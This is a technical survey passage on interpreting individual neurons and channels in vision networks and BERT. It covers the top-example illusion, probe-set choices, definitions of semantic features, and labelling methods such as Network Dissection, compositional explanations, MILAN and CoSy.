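Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how such a list can mislead. BERT is a language model, so their probe inputs were sentences instead of photographs. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from each dataset would have supported a different confident label. The sentences that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs in questions from the website Quora, dated historical events in Wikipedia passages, and characters taking out an object,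 such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, in novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. For 25 randomly selected neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top sets but only 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real properties of the top sentences. The patterns differed between datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. The annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for single neurons.

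"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction are of a different type in each dataset. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can share a topic that the neuron does not track in general. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

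Bolukbasi and colleagues left images to future work, and their result about sentences in BERT may not hold for photographs in a convolutional network. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives evidence of a similar problem in vision. It describes a channel in the last block of ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at the top photographs would miss the response to dogs.

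They also set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and the loss (the error that training reduces) changed on each of 50,000 validation photographs. The table shows the average share of a channel's total effect that came from the photographs that activated it most strongly.

| Photographs included | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
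| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 photographs are worth looking at because their effect per photograph is more than eight times the average. But photographs outside the top 15 account for over 99% of the total effect. This figure may overstate the importance of weak responses, because setting a channel to zero also removes its usual background level, which can slightly change the result for almost any photograph. Oikarinen and Weng add up these changes regardless of direction, so they don't cancel out.

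*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic labelling method, reports that its labels fit the top 0.1% of photographs quite well, but that the top 1% and 5% mostly show different concepts only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours fit these wider ranges better than labels for objects did. The object labels may still be correct, because the probe set has few photographs of each kind of object. The ImageNet validation set, for example, has 50 per category. A perfect detector for one category would rank those 50 highest, filling its top 0.1%, so the other 450 photographs in its top 1% would have to show something else.

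### Sampling from every level

The obvious remedy is to look at weaker activations too. Gorton cites the illusion as the reason for dividing the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and drawing random examples from each. These examples show what the feature responds to at each level, but one also needs a plot of the distribution to see how often each level occurs. The top interval may contain a handful of photographs, while the bottom interval contains hundreds of thousands.

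Channels look less consistent when a wider range of their activations is sampled. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives each channel separate labels for several ranges of activation. In a manual check of 128 channels, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that used only the highest activations put this share at 31%. Some increase is inevitable, since more labels give more chances for one of them not to fit. But about 15% of the channels responded to related concepts at every level, so a channel can have a consistent meaning across its whole range.

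Some studies add only the images that activate a unit least. In one set-up in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a model receives pairs of high- and low-activating images and has to name the property that separates them. The contrast helps to rule out properties that both groups share, but it can make the task too easy. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), the images that activate a unit least show corn, so people can pick the strongly activating image just by choosing the one with no corn, without understanding what the unit responds to.

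### Crops and overlays

Even with a good sample, the viewer has to work out which part of each photograph caused the response. The viewer can crop the photograph to the receptive field of the strongest cell. This works well in early layers, where the crop contains little besides the pattern, but in conv5_3 the crop shows most of the photograph. A tighter crop around the centre usually contains the cause, but it may cut off something that contributed to the response.

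Another option is to enlarge the map and lay it over the photograph. Bau, Zhu and colleagues do this with bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between neighbouring cells. The smooth outline can look more precise than it is, because the cells of conv5_3 are 16 pixels apart.

The colours can mislead too. *Resolving superposition in AI*, the microscopy study, sets all values below a map's median to zero and shows the 99.9th percentile in the brightest colour. Rescaling each map separately in this way makes a faint response look as bright as a strong one. Printing the actual activation next to the image lets readers tell them apart.

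### Which photographs to use

Any record is limited to what the probe images contain. If no photograph shows a stethoscope, a channel that detects stethoscopes will seem to detect something else, because some photographs will still rank highest. Zimmermann and colleagues choose their images from ImageNet's training set, which has around 1,280 photographs per category and so is more likely than the smaller validation set to include what a channel detects. The validation set, however, shows how a channel behaves on photographs that weren't used to set its weights.

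In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) argue that researchers have often overlooked the influence of the probe set. They prove that, for several common measures of how well a concept fits a channel, the error from using a limited sample shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes about four times as many images. For some measures, the error depends on the number of relevant images. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a concept, a set of 50,000 contains only about 50 examples from which to estimate how often the channel responds to that concept.

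They also tested how much labels for ResNet-50 channels depend on the particular sample. They drew 100 new sets of the same size from one probe set, with some images appearing several times and others not at all, and relabelled the channels each time. Labels from Network Dissection changed less between samples than those from CLIP-Dissect, which were also more abstract ("fostering", for example). Yan and colleagues suggest that this may be because Network Dissection uses the positions of the responses, which would be a reason to keep the maps. However, all 100 sets came from the same collection, so a label that was stable in this test could still fail on other kinds of photographs.

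Testing whether a channel's label holds beyond the images used to find it requires a different dataset. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a channel that seemed to detect aeroplanes in a VGG-16 network trained on Places365, then tested it on ImageNet. A threshold on the channel's maximum activation was enough to separate aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The aeroplane label largely held on the new dataset, unlike the song-title interpretation of BERT's neuron 221.

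## What gives a feature semantic content, and how a feature can lack it

The VGG-16 channel that picked out aeroplanes on an unfamiliar dataset is an easy case. It has a label, people know what the label means, and the label predicts fairly well how the channel responds to new photographs. Other features have only one or two of these properties, and whether they count as interpretable depends on the definition.

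### What the definitions require

Olah and colleagues call a feature meaningful if it "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Someone must be able to put the property into words, but the description can be a whole sentence, and the response can be noisy. The more demanding requirement is that the response be genuine. A channel that responds to fur, and therefore to most dogs, does not genuinely respond to dogs.

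In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues defined interpretability as alignment with a set of concepts that people had already labelled in images, so that a computer could score it. This makes different networks comparable. They acknowledge that a channel will score badly if it detects a concept missing from the set, even one that people understand well. They also use "semantic" broadly. The set contains colours, textures and materials as well as objects, parts and scenes, so a channel that detects red has semantic content by their standard. If "semantic" excludes purely visual properties such as colour, that channel is interpretable but not semantic.

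Later studies test human observers instead of using labels. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, for example, people pick the image that strongly activates a unit. They can pass this test without putting anything into words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be identified again in other contexts, and says that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". Its definition of a feature is stricter, because a feature's activation must both predict the concept and affect what the network does. A channel that detected dog heads perfectly, but that every later layer gave a weight of zero, would meet Olah and colleagues' definition but not this one. The survey is not entirely consistent, since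 it also ties the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret. Under that usage, a network could contain a concept that humans can't interpret without containing a feature for it.

### Names, descriptions and predictions

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three properties: having a name, being describable and being predictable.

A name is a word or label that already exists, while a description can be as long as it needs to be, such as "an edge from dark to light, tilted about 30 degrees". In a test by Bau and colleagues, human raters accepted descriptions of channels more often than names, especially in the first layer. They took an AlexNet trained on Places205, for which people had already written descriptions of the channels, and kept the channels whose descriptions the raters accepted, which left 57 of the 96 in the first layer and 194 of the 256 in the last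 convolutional layer. For these channels, raters accepted Network Dissection's automatic label in 37% of cases in the first layer and 71% in the last. A second group of raters accepted the human descriptions in 82% and 91% of cases, so fussy raters are not the main reason for the low first-layer figure. Bau and colleagues attribute it to their list of labels, whose colours and textures could express only a minority of the good descriptions.

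Someone who has looked at enough examples might be able to predict a channel's responses without being able to describe them, just as most people can recognise a relative's walk from a distance without being able to say what is distinctive about it. Conversely, the best label on a list may still be a poor match, and a fluent description may fail on new data, as the one about the meaning of songs did for BERT's neuron 221.

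A name or description is a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. We can test it by using it to predict the feature's responses to new images, and wrong predictions can refute it.

### A feature without a name

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes an unexpected feature in InceptionV1. Fifteen channels in mixed3a, an early module, respond when one side of their receptive field contains high frequencies and the other side contains low ones. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness varies across an image. It is high in fur or wire mesh and low in a clear sky or a blurred background.

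The photographs that activate one of these channels most strongly often show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the grille of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The channel also responds where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. "Boundary detector" would be a misleading name because all of these images contain a change in frequency, but only some contain the edge of an object where the channel responds.

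Tests with artificial images support this description. The researchers drew a fine pattern on one side of an image and a coarse pattern on the other, then rotated the image and varied the ratio between the patterns' frequencies. Each channel responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

The weights show how the network computes the feature. Two groups of channels in the layer below supply most of the input to all of the detectors. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones. For a detector that looks for detail on the left, a simplified version of the sum is

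fine(left) − coarse(left) + coarse(right) − fine(right)

If the left side is purely fine and the right side purely coarse, the result is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. A uniformly fine image gives 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. An image with a purely coarse left side and a purely fine right side gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Of the 20 channels in the next module with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of the later channels respond in much the same way whichever side has the detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar channels in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, each about 30% of the way through its network.

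A feature that responds to a change from fine to coarse detail is easy to describe, and we can predict how it will respond to images made to test it. It would probably still do badly in Network Dissection, because such a change is not an object, part, scene, material, texture or colour.

### A dog detector or a fur detector

The high-low frequency detector can be described well, but there is no everyday word for what it detects. By contrast, too many names fit a channel that responds to dogs. "Dog" and "dog fur" are both clear, and they predict almost the same responses on ordinary photographs.

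Suppose 100 of 1,000 probe images show dogs, and fur is visible in 95 of those and in 5 of the other 900. A channel that responds only to fur will agree with the label "dog" on 990 images, or 99%. Only the other ten images, which show five dogs with no visible fur and five furry things that are not dogs, are evidence against the label. A larger random sample would contain more such images, but the label would still look about 99% correct.

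A more efficient test uses images that separate the two hypotheses, such as a hairless dog, a bronze statue of a dog and a fur cushion. An object detector should respond to the hairless dog but not to the cushion. Many channels will probably fall in between, for example by responding only when fur and a snout appear together.

The weights can also help show what a channel represents. Olah and colleagues traced the dog-head channel in InceptionV1 back through several layers and found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other until a later channel combines them. Some channels in these pathways respond to a head joined to a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. A detector of fur, or of a jumble of eyes and snouts, would not need this arrangement. This is good evidence that the channel tracks more than texture, although it does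 not show how the channel would respond to the bronze dog.

### Semantic and visual dimensions in people and in VGG-16

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared how much of the content is semantic in a network and in people. They gave both the same task, picking the odd one out from photographs of three objects. Two objects count as similar if participants tend to keep them together whatever the third one is.

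The researchers used 4.7 million existing odd-one-out judgments that people had made about photographs of 1,854 objects. They compared these with choices calculated from VGG-16, using 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object. VGG-16 cannot pick an odd one out by itself, so they calculated its choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer. They measured the similarity of two photographs by multiplying their activations element by element and adding up the products. If three photographs had the activations (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 4), the similarity would be 6 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and 4 for the second and third. The first two are the most similar pair, so the third would be the odd one out. The researchers repeated this for 20 million sets of three.

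They then looked for a short list of numbers for each photograph that would reproduce the choices. Each position in the list is a *dimension*, and the number there indicates how strongly the photograph has some property. The method kept most numbers at or near zero and allowed no negative ones, since properties that cannot cancel each other out are easier to interpret. It produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

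Two experts independently viewed the photographs that scored highest on each dimension and classified the dimensions as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. VGG-16's semantic dimensions included food and technology, its visual ones included round, green and stringy, and one mixed dimension was green and organic. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in VGG-16.

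This bias towards visual properties also appeared in four other networks. A separate analysis based on numerical representations of text showed a similar pattern, so the result does not depend only on the raters' judgment. Within VGG-16, the bias was stronger in the convolutional layers than in the layer used for the main comparison.

The difference in clarity is smaller. The experts found 5 of the 68 human dimensions unclear (7.35%) and 6 of the network's 70 (8.57%).

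Mahner and colleagues then tested whether the labels given to VGG-16's readable dimensions were accurate. They highlighted the parts of a photograph that contributed most to a dimension, generated new images that scored as high as possible on it, and altered the colour, shape or background of existing images. The results largely agreed with the labels. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network's versions were only approximations, and less consistent than they should be if each tracked one specific property. The first two tests could easily miss this because they focus on what raises a dimension's score the most, which is where a label fits best.

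These figures are weak evidence of how many individual channels are interpretable, because each dimension can draw on many channels at once and the method is designed to favour readable dimensions.

### Why a feature can resist description

A channel without a label may be unreadable for quite different reasons, and the top photographs alone often cannot show which one applies.

| Reason | Evidence that would point to it |
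|---|---|
| Several unrelated triggers | The strong images fall into groups, and each group activates the channel by itself |
| A fragment of a code spread over channels | A weighted combination of channels has a clear description, although the single channels do not |
| A regularity people can't see | A simple program predicts the responses to new images, and people can't |
| No stable regularity | Neither people nor programs find a rule that holds on new images |
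| No activity | No image changes the channel's output, not even one synthesised to activate it |

As an example of unrelated triggers, Olah and colleagues describe a channel that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. A channel can have several triggers and still be interpretable. The dog-head channel responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which have few pixels in common but are both dog heads. Triggers therefore count as related or unrelated according to what the photographs show.

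A layer can encode a concept across several channels even when no single channel matches it. Suppose a layer has a channel d for dogs and a channel c for cars, and we replace them with d + c and d − c. Neither new channel matches a concept, but half their sum is exactly d. Bau and colleagues similarly mixed all 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by applying a random rotation, which made each new channel a weighted combination of all the original ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Reversing the rotation in the next layer restores the original class scores exactly, so the rotated layer contained the same information in a less readable form.

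Networks also do this on their own. InceptionV1 has a car channel in mixed4c, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. Each of those channels has two unrelated triggers and carries only part of the car feature, so the table's first two rows can describe the same channel.

It is hard to tell whether a feature has a regularity that people don't see or no regularity at all. Every feature follows a rule, because the network computes it the same way each time, but there may be no rule much shorter than the network's own arithmetic. One test is to fit a simple program to the feature's responses to some photographs and check whether it predicts the responses to others, preferably from a different source. If the program succeeds where people fail, the feature has a regularity that people don't see. If the program fails too, the test is inconclusive,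 because a better program might succeed.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and found some that the networks share. A pattern that recurs across such different networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Finding a feature in only one network is weaker evidence that it is an accident, because the feature may still be regular within that network.

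A channel that is zero on every probe image may still have semantic content, because it may respond to something the images don't show. Trying to synthesise an image that activates it is a better test. If this succeeds, the channel detects something rare or something absent from the collection.

### The feature or the vocabulary

When researchers call a feature "uninterpretable", they might only mean that they have no word for what it does. Bau and colleagues' first-layer results fit this view, since their list failed on channels that people could describe. Barez and colleagues note that concepts that matter to a network but don't match human categories remain underexplored. They also point out that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective choice, and that several descriptions can fit the same evidence.

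The high-low frequency detector supports the objection best, because a description made for a network later proved useful for an animal. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice and trained convolutional networks to predict their responses. They then used the networks to synthesise varied images for each neuron and showed these to the same mice. Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to a texture even when the texture shifted, and the other needed a fixed pattern. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the other part. Ding and colleagues say this closely parallels the detectors in artificial networks. The match isn't exact, because the description of those detectors doesn't include a fixed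 pattern, but both seem to help find object boundaries.

Interpretability is a relation between a feature and the people who study it, but it is not arbitrary. In the rotation experiment, only the channels changed and the list of concepts stayed the same, yet 80% of the matches disappeared. A feature can also be hard to interpret even when we have words for everything it responds to. For example, the channel that responds to both "cat face" and "front of a car" has no single description.

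A word added to the vocabulary is informative only if someone who has learned it from some images can apply it correctly to others. A word for "whatever activates channel 200" will fit every photograph recorded so far, even if no one can apply it to new ones. The term "high-low frequency detector" passed this test with the artificial images.

Missing words don't seem to be the main problem, since people can label most of the dimensions that recur consistently from network to network. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 vision models, 99 of them convolutional, to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Online raters labeled 1,059 of the dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions that recurred least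 and 4% of those that recurred most.

This counts against the strong form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the unreadable dimensions are noise. How often a dimension recurred across models was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to its own model's pattern of similarities between images. The dimensions specific to one model, most of them unreadable, therefore mattered about as much as the shared ones. The method also can't recover features in superposition, which share channels with other features, so some of the dimensions that raters found meaningless may be mixtures of features they would have recognised separately.

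## Scoring and labelling feature maps against named concepts

Checking each of the 512 channels in conv5_3 against about 1,200 concepts takes more than 600,000 comparisons, too many to do by eye. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates them. It treats each channel as a detector of a concept, such as a wheel, and measures how well the pixels the channel marks match the pixels people labelled with that concept. Most later methods extend this one or are meant to remove one of its restrictions.

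### Photographs with labelled pixels

Bau and colleagues built Broden ("broadly and densely labeled") by merging five older datasets. Every concept corresponds to an English word. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program assigned one of 11 colour names to every pixel.

| Type of concept | Concepts | Average images per concept |
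|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Broden has 1,197 concepts in total. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words belong to more than one type. A concept needs only ten images to be included, so the scores for some scenes depend on very few photographs.

### From a feature map to a label

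For each channel, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, placing each activation at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives a binary mask.
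5. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the mask and the concept, and the pixels that are in at least one of them. Add up each count over the dataset and divide the first total by the second. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
6. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

In symbols, with M for the channel's mask and L for the pixels labelled with the concept,

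IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Adding up the pixels across images before dividing gives more weight to images with large regions. Suppose the mask and the concept share 90 of the 100 pixels they cover together in one image and 0 of 900 in another. The average of the two IoUs is 0.45, but the IoU over both images is 90/1,000 = 0.09.

The sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's type. Some of the source datasets don't label parts, for example, so without this rule a wheel detector would score lower for marking unlabelled wheels.

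To describe a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that match at least one channel, so ten channels that match "dog" add only one to the count.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose a channel's mask covers 500 pixels in the whole dataset, a concept covers 900, and they share 100. Together they cover 500 + 900 − 100 = 1,300 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,300 = 0.077, almost twice the 0.04 needed for a label. But only 20% of the mask lies on the concept (its precision), and the mask covers only 11% of the concept (its recall). Even 54 shared pixels would be enough for a label, since 54/1,346 = 0.0401, although 89% of the mask would then lie outside the concept.

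This is a lenient threshold, though well above chance. If the dataset had 100,000 pixels, a randomly placed mask of 500 pixels would share 4.5 pixels with the concept on average, for an IoU of about 0.003. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage over chance, because the label is the best of about 1,200 candidates and some of them will fit better than average by luck.

The fixed threshold also limits the scores for common concepts. If sky covers 10% of the pixels, even a perfect sky channel, whose mask covers about 0.5%, can reach an IoU of only 0.5/10 = 0.05. If sky covers more than 12.5%, the channel's IoU is too low for it to get the label. Labels for concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the pixels can't be assigned either, because even a mask that contains all of a concept's pixels consists mostly of other pixels.

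The best channels score far above 0.04. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports IoUs above 0.25 for bus and aeroplane detectors in two of the deeper networks.

Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing out that moving it changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. That is a good reason to use it for comparing networks, but it doesn't make a label with an IoU of 0.05 trustworthy. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) still use the cut-off in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, where they treat units with an IoU below 0.04 as not interpretable.

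### Which concepts appear in which layers

In the human check on AlexNet, raters accepted a larger share of Network Dissection's labels for the last convolutional layer than for the first. Zhou and colleagues group the describable channels by type of concept.

| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | Labels accepted at conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 | 67% |
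| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 | 39% |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 75% |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 75% |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 | 75% |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 86% |
| All | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 | 71% |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 channels in the first layer, while objects, parts and scenes account for 151 of the 194 in the last. Texture labels are the weakest at conv5. Raters accepted descriptions written by people for 96% of those texture channels, so the problem is probably the automatic labels rather than the channels. In one case from conv4, people saw "windows" where Network Dissection assigned the label "chequered".

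In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied an updated version of the method to a VGG-16 trained on Places365. A segmentation model, which predicts what each pixel shows, replaced the hand-made labels for the probe images and raised the number of concepts to 1,825. However, the segmentation model's mistakes affect the scores.

The channels of conv5_3 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In conv5_1, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8, so the number of kinds of object nearly doubled over the last two layers while the number of parts fell slightly.

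The aeroplane channel that passed the test on ImageNet is one of these, and its IoU is only 0.09. A channel can evidently help show whether a photograph contains an aeroplane even if it outlines the aeroplane badly. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable with a 14 × 14 map.

### Which training tasks produce object detectors

Networks trained on Places have more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, including more object detectors, even though Places has no object labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because scenes consist of objects, so a network that can detect beds can recognise a bedroom more easily. Of the network designs compared, ResNet has the most detectors, followed by DenseNet (a later network with even more shortcuts), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

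The advantage of Places may come partly from how the detectors are counted. ImageNet networks need many channels to distinguish breeds of dog, but Broden has only a few labels for those channels, and each label counts only once. Much of Broden also comes from a dataset of scenes, so its labels may suit a scene classifier better.

Zhou and colleagues also continued training networks from one collection on the other, which shows more directly that the task shapes the channels. When they retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer kept their label. Two channels that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, which are common in the pasture and corral scenes in Places. Another switched from white dogs to waterfalls. In the opposite direction, several channels became dog detectors. For the 117 channels that changed label between ImageNet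 and Places, the old and new concepts often looked alike, with 47 pairs similar in shape, 31 in texture and 18 in colour.

Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Their training tasks were made from the images themselves, such as reassembling a puzzle or adding colour to a grey photograph. The network that added colour had almost no colour detectors, as expected given its grey input. By contrast, a network that learned to write captions had many object detectors. The counts also depend on design and training settings, including layer width and batch normalisation.

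### Labels that combine several concepts

Network Dissection gives each channel one label, which leaves out everything else the channel responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU but built labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers all pixels labelled as water or river except the blue ones.

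There are too many combinations to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a *beam search*. It extends each of the ten best labels found so far with every possible further concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single-concept labels to 0.099 with labels combining up to ten concepts. For one channel, the best single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer label that includes pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields has an IoU of 0.17. The channel detects sports grounds in general.

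The rise in IoU exaggerates the improvement, though. A search that allows ten concepts also allows one, so the best score cannot fall, and each extra concept is another chance to fit accidents of the probe images. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 channels themselves to judge whether the combinations made sense, and found a meaningful one in 69%. Some of these labels join words with no obvious connection, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but Broden has no word for those, so a person still had to work out what the label meant.

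Beam search can also miss the best label, because it drops concepts that are only useful in combination with others. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to guarantee finding the best label under the usual restrictions. For each unfinished label, their algorithm calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If another label is certain to do better, the algorithm discards the unfinished one without trying its extensions. On Broden this takes about 96 minutes per channel, roughly as long as the original beam search.

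Beam search returned a different label from the new algorithm for 9% of the channels in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The IoUs were close. Among the ResNet channels with different labels, the average was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the new algorithm.

Two labels with the same IoU can suggest different things about a channel. For one channel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the channel does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. But no probe image shows a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for that part of the label. The new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but does not suggest this.

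All these labels describe only a channel's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* instead divides the activations into several ranges and labels each one separately. Oikarinen and Weng drop the threshold and predict the activation itself as a weighted sum of concepts. A channel that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs could then have a large weight for "snow" and a small one for "dog", while a logical label could not show this difference. Weighted sums are also much faster to find than logical labels.

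### Labels from outside a fixed list

Methods that choose labels from a fixed list of concepts can't label a unit "vertical rails" if the list doesn't contain that phrase. *MILAN*, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), instead writes a free-form description of each unit. It uses a captioning model trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, three people looked at the image regions that activated it most strongly and described what the regions had in common.

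A captioning model tends to choose safe phrases that fit almost anything. MILAN counteracts this by scoring a description d for a set of image regions E as

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. Suppose "similar patterns" has a probability of 2% in both cases, while "splashes of water" has 1% for these regions and 0.01% in general. Without the second term, "similar patterns" would win. With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, the scores (in natural logarithms) are about −3.1 and −2.8, so "splashes of water" wins.

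On four networks kept out of its training data, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's labels were, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25. Logical labels scored 0.03 or less. The scores come from a language model that compares the meaning of texts. This comparison favours MILAN, which learned to write in the style of the human descriptions, whereas logical formulas look nothing like them. MILAN also makes mistakes that a fixed list would rule out, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Each description is based on only the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, so it can create the same illusion as any list of top examples.

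CLIP-Dissect and INVERT don't need labelled pixels. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes and compares both. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to judge how well an image and a text match, to find the words that best fit a channel's strongest images. It works with any list of words, and *CoSy* used the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's labels. INVERT needs labelled images but not outlines. It chooses the concept, or the logical combination of concepts, whose images the channel best separates from the rest. Because both methods reduce each feature map to one number, they can't check whether the channel responded in the right part of the image.

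The method in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps the locations of concepts without requiring a fixed list of them. The user names any concepts, a segmentation model marks them in the images, and a search combines them into a logical label.

### Labels from a hierarchy of concepts

*Concept induction* uses a program that reasons about a hierarchy of concepts. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) used a hierarchy derived from Wikipedia and applied the method to 64 neurons in a fully connected layer of a network that classifies ten kinds of scene. These neurons have no feature maps, but the same procedure would work for a channel reduced to one number per image.

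For each neuron, they made one group of the photographs that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and another of those that produced 20% or less. The program then searched for a concept present in the first group and absent from the second. A concept's score, called *coverage*, is the share of photographs that it puts in the correct group.

They tested the labels on new photographs from a Google image search. For 32 of the 64 neurons, at least 80% of the photographs found with the neuron's label activated it. Many neurons also responded to photographs found with other labels, so they then tested whether each of the 32 responded reliably more strongly to photographs found with its own label, and 29 did. The other three were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field", with coverages of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98. A nearly perfect fit to the photographs that produced a label is therefore weak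 evidence that the label is specific.

Neurons that pass still vary widely in how well they detect their concept. The crosswalk neuron is a useful detector because its median activation was 3.20 for crosswalks and 0 for other photographs. The fence neuron also passed, but its medians were 3.07 for fences and 1.61 for other photographs, so it is not much use as a detector.

### Grading labels with generated images

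Finding photographs to match every free-text label is laborious, so CoSy uses the label to prompt an image generator instead. It then runs the network on the generated images and on a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated images should activate the unit more strongly than the control photographs.

Kopf and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs, each with one generated image and one control image, in which the generated image has the higher activation. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. The *mean activation difference* (MAD) is the average activation for generated images minus the average for control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. For example, if the control activations are 1, 2 and 5 and the generated images give 4 and 6,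 the generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The MAD is about 1.1.

The procedure was checked on output units, whose correct labels are their class names. In four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random labels.

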